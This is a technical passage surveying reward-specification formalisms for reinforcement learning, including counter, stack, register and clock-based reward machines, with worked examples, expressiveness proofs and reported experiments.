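In the thesis's experiments on these two tasks, N and the number of letters were also small, drawn from 1, 2 and 3. For the letter task, an ordinary machine needs only seven working states at that size, and agents learned equally fast with either kind of machine.

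A small machine is also easier to proofread. In another of the thesis's tasks, a puck must follow three moving targets in turn for N steps each, and three counters store the steps remaining for each target. In the simplified diagram, the transition for the third target lowers the second counter instead of the third. A machine built from this diagram would never give the final reward, because its third counter would never reach 0. This mistake is visible in a diagram with three working states but would be hard to find in one with thousands.

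In 2023, Bester and colleagues also had ChatGPT write a specification from an English description. The task was to collect one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration. This task is regular and the resulting machine doesn't use a counter, so the demonstration didn't test whether a language model can write a specification with counters.

### Conditions other than zero

The zero test makes "exactly as many" easy to write, but the machine has no test for "at least M". There are several ways around this:

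- *Extra states.* The machine counts from 0 to M in its states, which takes M + 1 of them and no counter.
- *Counting down.* The machine sets a counter to M at the start and subtracts 1 for each event until it reaches 0. This takes one counter and one set-up transition, because a single transition can add any fixed number.
- *Testing by subtraction.* The machine subtracts 1 up to M times in silent moves, checks for zero before each subtraction, and then adds back what it subtracted. This keeps the count but takes about M extra states.

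Counting down uses the fewest resources, but it loses the total. The task "collect at least five letters, then make exactly as many coffees as letters" requires both the threshold and the total. The machine can use one counter for the total and either a second counter or six states for the threshold.

To check whether the agent has made more coffees than it has collected letters, the machine can store the difference between the totals in a counter. The zero test only shows whether the totals are equal, so the machine state has to record which total is larger and change whenever the difference passes through zero.

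### How two counters can imitate any computer

With silent moves, these operations are enough for any computation. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can imitate any Turing machine.

The construction starts by cutting the tape at the machine's current position. The symbols on each side form a stack, with the nearest symbol on top. To move along the tape, the machine takes a symbol off one stack and puts a symbol on the other.

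Each stack then becomes a number. If the only symbols are 0 and 1, the number 1 can represent the empty stack, and putting a symbol d on top turns n into 2n + d. Starting from an empty stack, putting on 1, 0 and 1 gives 3, then 6, then 13. To remove the top symbol, the machine divides the number by 2. The remainder is the symbol and the quotient is the remaining stack, so 13 gives the symbol 1 and the stack 6.

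The machine needs a loop and a spare counter to double a counter's value, because it can't do this in one move. It repeatedly subtracts 1 from the counter and adds 2 to the spare until the counter is 0, then moves the result back. To halve the value, it adds 1 to the spare for every 2 it subtracts, and its state records whether a 1 is left over. This takes three counters, one for each of the two stacks and a spare.

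Finally, the machine stores a, b and c in one counter as the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. It adds 1 to a by doubling this number and subtracts 1 by halving it. The value a is 0 exactly when the number is odd. The machine handles b and c in the same way, using 3 and 5 in place of 2, and the second real counter is the spare for all these loops. If a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1, the stored number is 360. Adding 1 to a changes it to 720, which takes 360 rounds of the doubling loop and another 720 rounds to move the result back.

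The encyclopedia article *Counter machine* notes that the Turing machine has to be suitably encoded. A counting reward automaton can do the encoding itself, because it can use silent moves to add each event to a stored stack before it reads the next one.

This construction is impractical for writing real specifications. A stack of 20 symbols corresponds to a number above one million, so the combined number has more than 300,000 digits. The construction matters because it shows what the machines can compute, and therefore that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given reward is reachable.

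### Silent moves and the claim to cover every language

Bester and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their machines can model reward functions expressible in any formal language, which is too broad. A formal language is any set of finite event sequences, and there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many machines, so most formal languages have no machine. The paper also makes a narrower claim, for recursively enumerable languages, those in which success is semi-decidable.

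The thesis further narrows the claim to decidable languages. The language must be decidable because the agent must receive a reward at every step, including after an unsuccessful sequence. If the machine enters an endless loop of silent moves, it never outputs the reward for that step and training hangs.

Even this narrower claim needs an unlimited number of silent moves, which the thesis's learning set-up does not include. The thesis chooses counters partly because they are Turing-complete and partly because the machine updates once after each step of the agent. These reasons conflict, because two counters are Turing-complete only with unlimited computing time. The definition of the product and the learning algorithms apply δ exactly once per environment step, and the thesis's upper limit on the counters also assumes one transition per step.

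The definition also doesn't specify which move comes first when a configuration allows both a silent move and an event-reading move. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) prevents this conflict in machines with a stack by forbidding event-reading moves for any state and top symbol that have a silent move. A specifier can adopt the same rule for counters.

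The specifier can also check for endless loops by drawing only the silent transitions and looking for cycles. If there are none, the machine makes at most as many silent moves in a row as it has working states. A cycle that lowers a counter each round and exits at 0 will also stop, though it takes as many rounds as the counter's starting value. No algorithm can decide, for every machine with silent cycles, whether it always stops.

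### Reversed paths

Without silent moves, counters cannot handle some tasks that are easy with a stack. One is retracing a route through left and right doors, because each of the 2ⁿ routes through n doors needs its own configuration. If a transition changes a counter by at most m, each counter has at most mn + 1 values after n steps. A machine with |U| states and k counters therefore has at most |U| × (mn + 1)ᵏ configurations. This bound grows polynomially with n, so it is smaller than 2ⁿ when n is large.

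For example, a machine with ten states and two counters that change by at most 1 per step has at most 10 × 12² = 1,440 possible configurations after 11 doors, but there are 2,048 routes. Two routes must therefore share a configuration, and the machine then gives the wrong reward for one of them. Adding states, counters or a fixed number of silent moves per event only increases the route length at which this happens. This argument comes from Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg's *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968).

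Unlimited silent moves make the task possible but very slow. Varricchione and colleagues built a counting machine for a maze in which the agent must find treasure and return by the same route. They numbered the four directions from 0 to 3 and stored the route as a number in base 4. A transition can add only a fixed amount, so the machine builds large powers of 4 by adding 4 repeatedly. The 20th step alone can take about 200 billion additions. The machine must also store the route's length, because "up" is the digit 0 and the number doesn't show how many "up" steps end a route.

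An agent trained with this machine learned the task in a 5 by 5 maze but not in 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 mazes. Varricchione and colleagues think the exponential number of counter operations used up the time limit for each episode. Spreading the route over several counters would make the numbers smaller, but they would still grow exponentially with the route's length.

The letter and mail tasks avoid this problem because they depend only on totals. Their counters change by a fixed amount at each event, and the machines need no silent moves.

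### Counters without a zero test

Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg remark in *Real Time Counter Machines* that defining a counter machine takes little more than vector addition. Removing the zero test leaves a vector addition system with states, which has finitely many states and counters. Each transition adds a fixed integer to each counter, and the system can take the transition only if no counter would become negative.

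This design can express "never deliver more coffees than you have made". Making a coffee adds 1 to the counter, delivering one subtracts 1, and the system blocks a delivery when the counter is 0. To require at least M coffees before the agent enters the office, the design subtracts M from the counter and then adds it back. The subtraction is impossible if the counter is below M.

However, it can't give a reward as soon as two totals are equal, because that requires detecting zero during the run. It can express equality at the end if a run succeeds only when all its counters finish at 0. Sheila Greibach's "partially blind" counter machines use this rule. Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro study the version that reads one event per step. This version recognises the languages of Petri nets, a common model of concurrent processes.

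A specifier can easily reintroduce the zero test by accident. Suppose the machine gives a reward of −1 when the agent tries to deliver a coffee it doesn't have, and then lets the run continue. The machine responds differently when the counter is 0, which is a zero test. The weaker design requires a blocked delivery to end the run.

Without a zero test, the machine can't repeat a loop until a counter is empty, so Minsky's construction no longer works. But an algorithm can then decide whether the machine can reach a given configuration.

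### Current code and a successor

Varricchione and colleagues ran the latest public version of Bester and colleagues' code for their 2025 comparison. In that version of the letter task, the A turns into a B with probability ½ each time the agent sees it, so N follows a geometric distribution, as in the thesis. N has no maximum, but it exceeds 10 in only about one episode in a thousand, so an agent rarely trains on large counts.

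*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) introduces RML Reward Machines, which let the specifier write the task in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) instead of drawing a machine with counters. RML is a language for writing monitors, which are programs that check a system's events against a specification. It can express counting, conditions with parameters and behaviour that depends on earlier observations. An earlier system, RML-Gym, already used such monitors in reinforcement learning, but the new design also gives the agent the monitor's state and adds intermediate rewards. If the monitor counts without a limit, it too has infinitely many possible states.

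## Specifying a task with a stack

A stack can handle the reversed paths that counters handle inefficiently, because it keeps the moves in order. If the machine puts each move on the stack on the way out, the moves come off in reverse on the way back, which is the order in which the agent has to undo them. The pushdown reward machine of Varricchione and colleagues is a reward machine with one such stack.

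### How the machine works

A pushdown reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U, u₀ and F have the same meaning as in an ordinary reward machine. Σ contains the inputs that the labelling function can produce, Γ is a finite set of stack symbols, and Z is the symbol on the stack at the start. The configuration consists of the machine state and the whole stack, but each transition depends only on the top symbol, z:

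- δᵤ(u, σ, z) gives the next state and a string of stack symbols that replaces z.
- δᵣ(u, σ, z) gives the reward, which is a number.

As with counters, σ is either an input or ε. Every stack operation can be written as replacing the top symbol z with a string. If the leftmost symbol of the string becomes the new top, replacing z with az pushes a, replacing z with the empty string removes z, and replacing z with z leaves the stack unchanged. One transition can push many symbols but remove only one. In one of Varricchione and colleagues' test tasks, a single event at the start of the episode determines a list of delivery stops. A machine can push the whole list in one transition and then remove one stop per delivery.

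The machine must be deterministic. The rule against mixing silent and event-reading moves for the same state and top symbol doesn't fully ensure this, because the definition also allows transitions that ignore the top symbol. If a state has one transition for "coffee" with any top symbol and another for "coffee" with the symbol "a" on top, both apply when "a" is on top. Whoever writes the machine can avoid the conflict by naming the top symbol in every transition and pushing it back if it should stay.

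### The maze task

For the treasure maze, Varricchione and colleagues describe the successful event sequences with a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols:

S → P start

P → up P down | down P up | left P right | right P left | treasure

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A derivation begins with S and applies the rules until only events remain. For a treasure two moves away, it might run as follows:

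1. S
2. P start
3. right P left start
4. right up P down left start
5. right up treasure down left start

Each rule for a move adds the move and its opposite, one on each side of P, so the two halves of the path always match. The grammar is context-free because every rule rewrites a single symbol, regardless of what surrounds it.

The machine has two working states, "outbound" and "return". It reads "treasure" or "start" in the same step as the move that reaches the cell with that label.

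- In "outbound", the machine pushes every move. If the move reaches the treasure, the machine also changes to "return".
- In "return", the opposite of the top symbol removes that symbol. If this move reaches the start, the task ends with a reward of 1.
- In "return", any other move ends the task with a reward of −1.

Suppose the agent reaches the treasure by going right, up, up and left. Varricchione and colleagues list only the four directions as stack symbols, so the table includes an added initial symbol, #, to mark the bottom of the stack. Stacks are written with the top on the left.

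| Step | Move | State after | Stack after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | outbound | # | none |
| 1 | right | outbound | right # | 0 |
| 2 | up | outbound | up right # | 0 |
| 3 | up | outbound | up up right # | 0 |
| 4 | left, to the treasure | return | left up up right # | 0 |
| 5 | right | return | up up right # | 0 |
| 6 | down | return | up right # | 0 |
| 7 | down | return | right # | 0 |
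| 8 | left, to the start | success | # | 1 |

On the way back, the top symbol alone determines the correct move, so an agent can learn this task with a policy that receives only the top of the stack.

The machine never checks that the stack is empty, and "outbound" has no transition for a move that leads back to the start before the agent has found the treasure. If a specifier adds that transition and has it push the move, the machine can give the reward too early. Suppose the agent goes right, then left, and then up to the treasure. When it moves back down, it reaches the start, so the machine gives the reward with "left" and "right" still on the stack.

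The specifier can fix this by using four extra stack symbols for the first move of the episode. The machine recognises the first move because # is then on top of the stack. The machine gives the reward only when it removes one of these four symbols. Checking for # doesn't work directly, because the machine reads the top symbol before removing it, and at the last step that symbol is still a move.

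Another problem is that the labels record the action the agent chose even if it didn't move. If the agent walks into a wall on the way out, the machine pushes a move that never happened. On the way back, the machine then requires the opposite move from the same cell, which may take the agent off its route. A labelling function that reports the actual change of position avoids this.

A stack can also reduce the number of states a machine needs for a regular task. In another of Varricchione and colleagues' tasks, the agent touches eight balls numbered from 2 to 9, in any order, and the machine pushes "even" or "odd" for each. The agent must then touch an "even" or "odd" ball to match the top symbol, repeating this until the stack is empty. A finite machine needs 431 working states for this task, 181 for the first phase and 250 for the second. With a stack, two are enough if there is an event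 for the disappearance of the last numbered ball.

### Tasks that need a guess

In the maze, the treasure marks the point where the machine stops pushing symbols onto the stack and starts removing them. Without such a marker, recognizing a sequence followed by its reverse requires guessing where the middle is, which a deterministic machine cannot do. Pushdown reward machines are deterministic, so they cover only the deterministic context-free tasks, a smaller class than the context-free tasks.

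This class includes every task with an LR(k) grammar, a type of grammar common in programming-language compilers. A parser for such a grammar reads the input from left to right and looks at most k symbols ahead. Varricchione and colleagues suggest compiling these grammars into pushdown reward machines, as other programs compile LTLf formulas into ordinary reward machines, but leave this to future work.

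### Turning a counter into a stack

Every counting reward automaton with one counter has an equivalent pushdown reward machine. Varricchione and colleagues construct it with two stack symbols. The marker # stays at the bottom, and each unit of the counter becomes one □ above it, so a count of 3 is the stack □□□#. The counter is 0 exactly when # is on top, so checking the top symbol replaces the zero test.

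To add m, the machine pushes m copies of □ in a single transition. Subtracting takes more transitions because each can remove only one symbol. If the automaton subtracts 3 as it goes from state q to state q′, the new machine needs three helper states, h₁, h₂ and h₃. It reads the event and goes from q to h₁ without changing the stack. It then makes three silent moves, to h₂, h₃ and q′, and removes one □ on each. If # is on top, the machine leaves it there, so the count stops at 0, as in the 2023 definition of Bester and colleagues.

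The construction gives the transition's reward at the wrong time, on the last silent move. The product of environment and machine uses only the reward of the move that reads the event, so the agent would receive nothing for any transition that lowers the counter. The specifier can attach the reward to the event-reading move instead, since the automaton has already determined the reward by then. That move can also remove the first □, which saves one helper state per subtraction.

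In the letter task, the machine pushes □ for each A and removes one for each C. After A, A, B and C, the stack is □#. The last C leaves only #, and the reward comes one transition later, as with the counter. As in the maze, the machine can instead push a different symbol for the first A. That symbol is then on top when the last C arrives, so the machine can give the reward immediately.

### Between one counter and two

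A stack that uses only one kind of symbol above its marker is equivalent to a counter. With two or more kinds, it can also record order, as the maze requires, so one stack is strictly more expressive than one counter. Two counters are strictly more expressive than one stack because they can simulate any Turing machine.

The second comparison depends on unlimited silent moves. If a machine makes only one transition per environment step, as in Bester's thesis, each design can specify tasks that the other cannot. One stack can handle the maze, but no fixed number of counters can. Checking for equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs in sequence is possible with two counters but not with one stack.

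A stack can store one symbol for each A and remove one for each B, but it is then empty when the Cs begin. The pumping lemma for context-free languages proves that no other way of using the stack works. Each context-free language has a length p such that every successful sequence of at least p events contains a stretch of at most p events in which two pieces, not both empty, can be repeated together any number of times and the whole sequence still succeeds.

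In a sequence of p As, then p Bs, then p Cs, a stretch of p events cannot contain both As and Cs, because all the Bs lie between them. Repeating the two pieces therefore adds events of at most two types, so the three totals are no longer equal. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) uses a language of this kind to show that controllers with a tape can do more than controllers with a stack.

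The mail task from Bester and colleagues has the same structure if the machine has to check that the numbers of letters, coffees and deliveries all match. Requiring the agent to deliver each coffee before making the next can remove the difficulty, because each coffee and its delivery then form a pair, and one counter can compare the number of pairs with the number of letters.

A stack also cannot handle some tasks that depend on order. "Return by the same route" is context-free, but "walk the same route again from the start" is not, because the machine would need the oldest move first, and that move is at the bottom of the stack.

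### Recursive Markov decision processes

The stack can also be part of the environment. *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* (Etessami and Yannakakis, first version 2005) introduced such a model for programs whose procedures call one another. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) developed learning algorithms for it.

A recursive MDP is a finite collection of components. Each component resembles an ordinary MDP but also has entry nodes, exit nodes and boxes. A box represents a call to a component, which may be the one that contains the box. A run proceeds as follows:

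1. When the run reaches a box, the box goes onto the call stack, and the run continues from an entry node of the called component.
2. When the run reaches an exit node, the top box comes off the stack. The run continues in the calling component from the point on that box that corresponds to the exit.
3. If the stack is empty when the run reaches an exit node, the run ends.

The full state consists of the call stack and the current node. Since the stack has no maximum height, a finite description can define an MDP with infinitely many states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues avoid this in their hierarchies by forbidding a machine to call itself.

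Hahn and colleagues describe an agent that must reach a target before its battery runs out. The battery has no maximum capacity. Each step at a charging station adds one unit, and every action uses one. In the recursive MDP, charging calls a component and using a unit returns from a component, so the height of the call stack is the battery level. An ordinary reward machine cannot track this level, but a single counter could, because all the units are alike.

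### One exit or several

Etessami and Yannakakis compare entries to a procedure's parameters and exits to its return values. A component with only one exit returns no information, so the caller continues in the same way whatever happened during the call.

In Hahn and colleagues' model of a cloud server, a routine for handling interruptions can either upgrade a task's priority or leave it unchanged, and it has one exit for each outcome. When the routine calls itself, it skips a second call if the first ended at the "upgraded" exit. Without the option to upgrade, one exit would be enough.

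The battery example needs many exits because the agent moves as it uses a unit, and the calling component has to continue from the new position. On a 5 by 5 grid, a component may need 25 exits, one for each cell. With a single exit, the model would lose the agent's position.

Recursive MDPs with several exits are equivalent to probabilistic pushdown systems, which are MDPs with an unbounded stack. Recursive MDPs with one exit per component correspond to simpler models, including probabilistic context-free grammars. These are still more expressive than finite MDPs, and some questions that are undecidable with several exits are decidable with one.

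### The link to pushdown reward machines

Hahn and colleagues name "context-free reward machines" as an application and state that recursive MDPs with several exits can express any context-free requirement on a finite MDP. In 2025, Varricchione and colleagues pointed out that Hahn and colleagues gave no formal argument for this application, but they also left a formal link with pushdown reward machines to future work. No proof seems to have appeared since.

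A translation would probably turn each stack symbol into a component whose nodes pair an environment state with a machine state. Pushing a symbol would call its component, and removing the symbol would exit from it. For the maze, this gives five components, one for each direction and one for #.

When a pushdown reward machine is translated into a recursive MDP, calls and returns must not be discounted, because the recursive MDP treats them as separate steps while the reward machine changes its stack within an environment step. Hahn and colleagues also maximise total undiscounted reward and represent a discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step. To end a run inside several nested calls, every component needs an extra exit that leads straight to its caller's extra exit, so a model with one exit per component becomes a model with two.

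In Hahn and colleagues' palindrome task, an agent in a 3 by 3 grid must reach the central cell with a sequence of moves that has even length and reads the same forwards and backwards. The agent can add moves without changing its position by walking into walls. Nothing in the environment marks the middle of the sequence, so they attach a nondeterministic stack machine and give the agent a special action that marks the middle by resolving the machine's nondeterministic choice. If the labelling function reported that action as an event, a deterministic pushdown reward machine could check the task too.

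## Specifying a task with numeric registers and clocks

A reward may depend on a parcel's room number, a robot's fuel level or the time since the last delivery. Counters and stacks record which events have happened, while a register can hold a value that came with an event. How much memory a register adds depends on what the machine is allowed to do with that value.

### What the machine may do with a register

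| Permitted operations | Example of a task | Values in a finite environment |
|---|---|---|
| Store a value and test whether a later value equals it | Return the parcel to the room it came from | Only values the environment has produced |
| Also compare values by size and keep the smaller or larger | Stay at least as far from the wall as on the first lap | Only values the environment has produced |
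| Reset to 0, let time increase it, and compare it with constants | Deliver the coffee within ten minutes | No upper limit, but all large values are equivalent |
| Add to it and compare it with another register | Deliver as many coffees as letters | No upper limit |

Storing, comparing and taking a minimum never create a new number. If the environment has finitely many values, registers limited to these operations therefore have finitely many possible contents. For a parcel that may come from any of 500 rooms, one register holding the room number replaces 500 machine states. Such registers provide more than finite memory only if the environment has infinitely many values, such as real-valued positions.

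Addition removes this limit. If a machine can add 1 to a register and test whether two registers are equal, three registers x, y and z provide two counters, x − z and y − z. Adding 1 to x raises the first counter. Adding 1 to both y and z lowers it and leaves the second unchanged. The first counter is 0 when x = z. Minsky's construction needs only two such counters, so a machine with addition and equality tests can simulate a computer, even if every register holds a whole number. Levina and colleagues avoid giving their numeric reward machines this power by allowing only finitely many values, which can only decrease.

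With multiplication, the machine also needs fewer steps. In the treasure maze, a counting machine needed exponentially many operations to store the route, but a real-valued register r needs only one per move. The four directions are numbered 1 to 4, and r starts at 0. To store move d, the machine replaces r with (r + d)/5. After moves 2 and 3, r is 0.4 and then 0.68. The whole-number part of 5r is the latest move, here 3, and replacing r with 5r − 3 restores 0.4. The register is therefore a stack, and two of them can imitate a Turing machine without long counting loops. In practice, rounding limits the length of the route, and an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number can hold only about 20 moves.

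### Registers that test only equality

Register automata are the standard model for storing values and testing equality. *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) uses them to describe software such as network-protocol servers. Each event carries a value. A transition can require the new value to equal or differ from the value in a register, and can store the new value in a register.

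The example automaton uses one register to accept sequences of up to three values that read the same forwards and backwards. For the sequence 3, 1, 3, it stores the first 3, moves to a non-accepting state because 1 is different, and then accepts because the last value equals the stored 3. Sequences of four values need two registers, and no fixed number is enough if the length is unlimited.

The result depends only on which values are equal, so the sequence 8, 2, 8 gives the same result as 3, 1, 3. An analysis can therefore group the infinitely many possible register contents into finitely many patterns, according to which registers hold the same value.

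### Registers that grade progress

In some designs, the registers measure how well the agent is doing, and a finite machine could decide whether it has succeeded. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduced SPECTRL, a language and compiler for robot tasks. A user can specify that the robot must achieve a condition, maintain another condition throughout, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. The paper's main example is "reach q, then reach p, while avoiding obstacle O and keeping some fuel".

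The compiler turns the specification into a task monitor, a finite-state machine with real-valued registers. This example needs four:

- x₁ stores 1 minus the distance to q when the robot completes the first subtask.
- x₂ stores 1 minus the distance to p when it completes the second.
- x₃ holds the smallest distance to the obstacle so far. At every step, the monitor replaces x₃ with min(x₃, current distance).
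- x₄ holds the lowest fuel level so far, with the same kind of update.

The last two registers start at infinity. If the robot's distances from the obstacle are 3, 1.5 and 2, x₃ becomes 3, then 1.5, and stays there. Suppose the robot comes within 0.4 of q and 0.2 of p and finishes with 2 units of fuel. The registers then hold 0.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 2, and the final reward is the smallest of these, 0.6.

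A robot may pass q several times at different distances, and the best moment to count q as reached is clear only afterwards. SPECTRL therefore lets the agent choose, as an extra part of each action, when to move the monitor to its next state. A run satisfies the specification if and only if some series of these choices leads to a positive reward.

The formal definition of a task monitor allows any function as a register update, including any arithmetic operation, but the monitor in the example only stores values and takes minima. To decide only whether the robot has succeeded, the monitor could just remember which targets the robot has reached and whether it has broken a constraint.

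The grade compares distances with fuel, so changing the unit of fuel can change which register determines the reward. The grade also rewards wide margins, so in a random environment, a policy that sometimes fails but usually has wide margins can get a higher average reward than one that always succeeds narrowly. Jothimurugan and colleagues' guarantee that their additional partial rewards preserve the optimal policy covers only deterministic environments.

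In the experiments, a simulated robot had to visit up to five targets in order while avoiding an obstacle. SPECTRL learned policies that succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time, although one of the five runs on each of the two longest tasks stayed well below 100 per cent. Two methods without a monitor did poorly with three or more targets, because the right move from a position depended on which targets the robot had already visited. The monitor's finite states supply that information, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of the registers. Without partial rewards for unfinished tasks, the learner made progress only if it happened to find a policy that completed the task.

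### Flags for time limits

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic with inequalities over real-valued signals and with time limits. It can express, for example, "at every time from 0 to 10, visit both A and B within the next three steps".

*Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) uses this task to show why the agent needs memory. The agent moves along a line where region A runs from −2.5 to 0 and region B from 0 to 2.5. It is now at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it must return to A immediately. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it can stay where it is.

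The agent could store its recent positions, but an environment with m states has mᵗ histories of length t. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, instead store one number, called a flag, for each part of the formula that has its own time limit. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give a version with whole numbers. For "visit A within T steps", the rule is:

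- If the agent is in A, set the flag to T + 1.
- Otherwise, subtract 1 unless the flag is already 0.

The agent is within the time limit as long as the flag is above 0. With T = 3, the two histories give these flags for A:

| First history | Flag | Second history | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

After the first history, one more step outside A brings the flag to 0 and violates the specification, while after the second, the agent can spend two more steps outside A. For "stay in A for T steps", the flag counts up while the agent is in A, stops at T + 1 and returns to 0 if the agent leaves.

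Each flag has T + 2 possible values, so a task with such flags is regular. Venkataraman and colleagues check the current position separately and need only T + 1 values. They tested a robot that had to keep visiting two regions of a 36-cell grid. With a limit of four steps, training took 18 minutes with flags and 290 minutes with stored histories. With a limit of five steps, flags give 36 × 6² = 1,296 states, while histories of six positions give about 2.2 billion, and the table for the histories exceeded the software's maximum array size. The policies trained with flags satisfied the specification in 68 to 84 per cent of test runs, depending on the time limit.

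These flags cover only formulas with limited nesting of temporal operators, and Kalagarla and colleagues also require the inner time limits to be equal. Ikemoto and Ushio rescale the flags to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 for input to a neural network, but each flag still has finitely many values. *TGPO* (2025) uses both flags and stored histories as baselines, with neural networks in place of Q-learning tables.

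STL can also supply the events for an ordinary reward machine. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) do this in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* using STL's robustness score, which is positive if a signal satisfies a formula and larger if it does so by a wider margin. For "x > 5", the score is x − 5. For "eventually", it is the highest score in the time window. An event occurs when the score passes a threshold.

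The reward machine stays finite, and a separate monitor evaluates the recent signal. The agent can also see the score, but it can't tell from the score when the best value will drop out of the window. The score can therefore be less informative than a flag about how much time the agent has left. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short windows for events and use formulas with long time spans to evaluate complete episodes.

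### Registers that define the task

In the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), stored values can determine which events count as success. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli build reward machines from RML monitors in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*.

An RML specification can bind variables to the values in an event. The pattern move(x, y) matches any move and stores its direction as x and its distance as y. The specification can then require a move of distance y in the direction opposite to x. One rule covers every distance, whereas an ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of direction and distance.

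A specification can also carry a number from one step to the next. For "N As, then N Bs", Donnelly and colleagues start with the term A⟨1⟩ and use two rules:

- A⟨n⟩ reads an A and continues as either A⟨n + 1⟩ or B⟨n − 1⟩.
- B⟨n⟩ reads a B. It then continues as B⟨n − 1⟩ if n is above 0, and finishes otherwise.

The monitor's state is the term that remains after each event:

| Event | Remaining term |
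|---|---|
| none | A⟨1⟩ |
| A | A⟨2⟩ or B⟨0⟩ |
| A | A⟨3⟩ or B⟨1⟩ |
| B | B⟨0⟩ |
| B | nothing left, success |

The second A rules out B⟨0⟩, because that term can read only a B. Every further A produces a new term, so the set of monitor states is infinite, and so is the product with the environment. Tabular Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues suggest giving the number directly to a learner that generalises between values, such as a neural network, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. Their experiments need only finitely many monitor states.

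They state that RML's exact expressive power, closure properties and decidability remain open questions. If a term can carry two numbers and change and test each of them, Minsky's construction gives part of the answer. Each event could drive one step of a computation, and reward reachability allows runs of any length, so reachability would be undecidable for the language as a whole. The open question would then be which restricted forms of RML have decidable reachability.

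The same problem would affect the monitor's verdicts. By definition, the verdict "False" means that no continuation of the run can succeed, so no monitor can always give this verdict correctly if reachability is undecidable.

Donnelly and colleagues ran two learning experiments and one comparison of specification size, all on variants of the letter task.

The letter A displayed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to find B, C and N Ds. The counting reward automata used for comparison had transitions only for N up to 3. Within that range, RML agents learned faster than agents using plain Q-learning with a counting automaton, but more slowly than agents using counterfactual experience. Above 3, the counting automata failed and RML succeeded for every N. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary. Seven more transitions would extend the counting automaton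 to 10, and an ordinary reward machine would need 31 working states. RML's advantage in this experiment is that nobody has to list the possible numbers in advance.

With N fixed at 1, the RML agents, which see the monitor state, learned the task within 1,000 episodes, with or without intermediate rewards. Agents using RMLGym, which hides the monitor state, did not learn it reliably because they couldn't tell whether they had already seen B. A small finite machine can express this task, so seeing the monitor state can help even when a task does not need unbounded memory.

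**Specification size.** The agent had to see N As and a B, followed by C if N was below a threshold M and by D otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues found that the number of branches the specification needs is constant for RML but grows in proportion to M for ordinary reward machines. They report the same growth for counting reward automata, because these can only test whether a counter is zero. But a counting automaton can avoid the growth by counting down from M and testing for zero at B. RML is still easier to read, because the specifier can write the comparison directly.

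### Clocks and time limits

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. All the clocks start at 0 and advance with time. A transition can have a guard that compares clocks with whole-number constants, and it can reset some clocks to 0. Rewards can depend on transitions and on the time spent waiting in a machine state.

For the task "deliver the coffee within ten time units of picking it up", the machine resets clock x at the event "coffee". At the event "office", the guard x ≤ 10 leads to success and the guard x > 10 leads to failure. Guards for the same state and events must not overlap, so that the machine stays deterministic.

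The agent chooses a delay d together with each ordinary action. The action takes one time unit, so every clock advances by d + 1. The discount depends on the elapsed time. In one example with γ = 0.9, two runs take the same actions and each wait for three time units in total. They differ only in where they spend one of those units. The return is 6.4 if the penalty for waiting there is 1, and 5.1 if it is 4.

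With digital time, clock values and delays are whole numbers. If M is the largest constant in any guard, all clock values above M satisfy the same guards, so the machine can treat them as one value. Each clock has M + 2 possible values, or 12 in the coffee example. With k clocks, the product has at most |S| × |U| × (M + 2)ᵏ states, and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

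Roy and colleagues also limit delays to M. They prove that longer delays cannot help if the reward for waiting is always negative and the remaining return is positive at every decision. But if the agent expects a loss, a longer delay can help because it discounts the loss more.

Digital clocks need only finite memory. If the labelling function also reports the capped delay, an ordinary reward machine can use one state for each combination of machine state and clock values. The same is true of the STL flags, because each counts the steps since an event and stops at a limit. Clocks save the specifier from writing out those states, and the new actions let the agent decide to wait.

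### Real-valued time

With real-valued time, the agent can also wait a fraction of a unit, which can change the best return considerably. In another of Roy and colleagues' examples, the agent must wait more than 0 but less than 1 time unit before its first move. A delay of 0.1 gives a return of 11.13, while the whole-number delays 0 and 1 give −3.7 and −4.1. Shorter delays bring the return closer to 11.3, but a delay of exactly 0 violates the guard. No policy is optimal, so the aim is to find one within some small ε of the best possible return.

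A clock now has infinitely many values even below M, but an algorithm can group them into finitely many regions. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if they agree on three things:

- the whole-number part of each clock, up to M;
- which clocks are exactly at a whole number;
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

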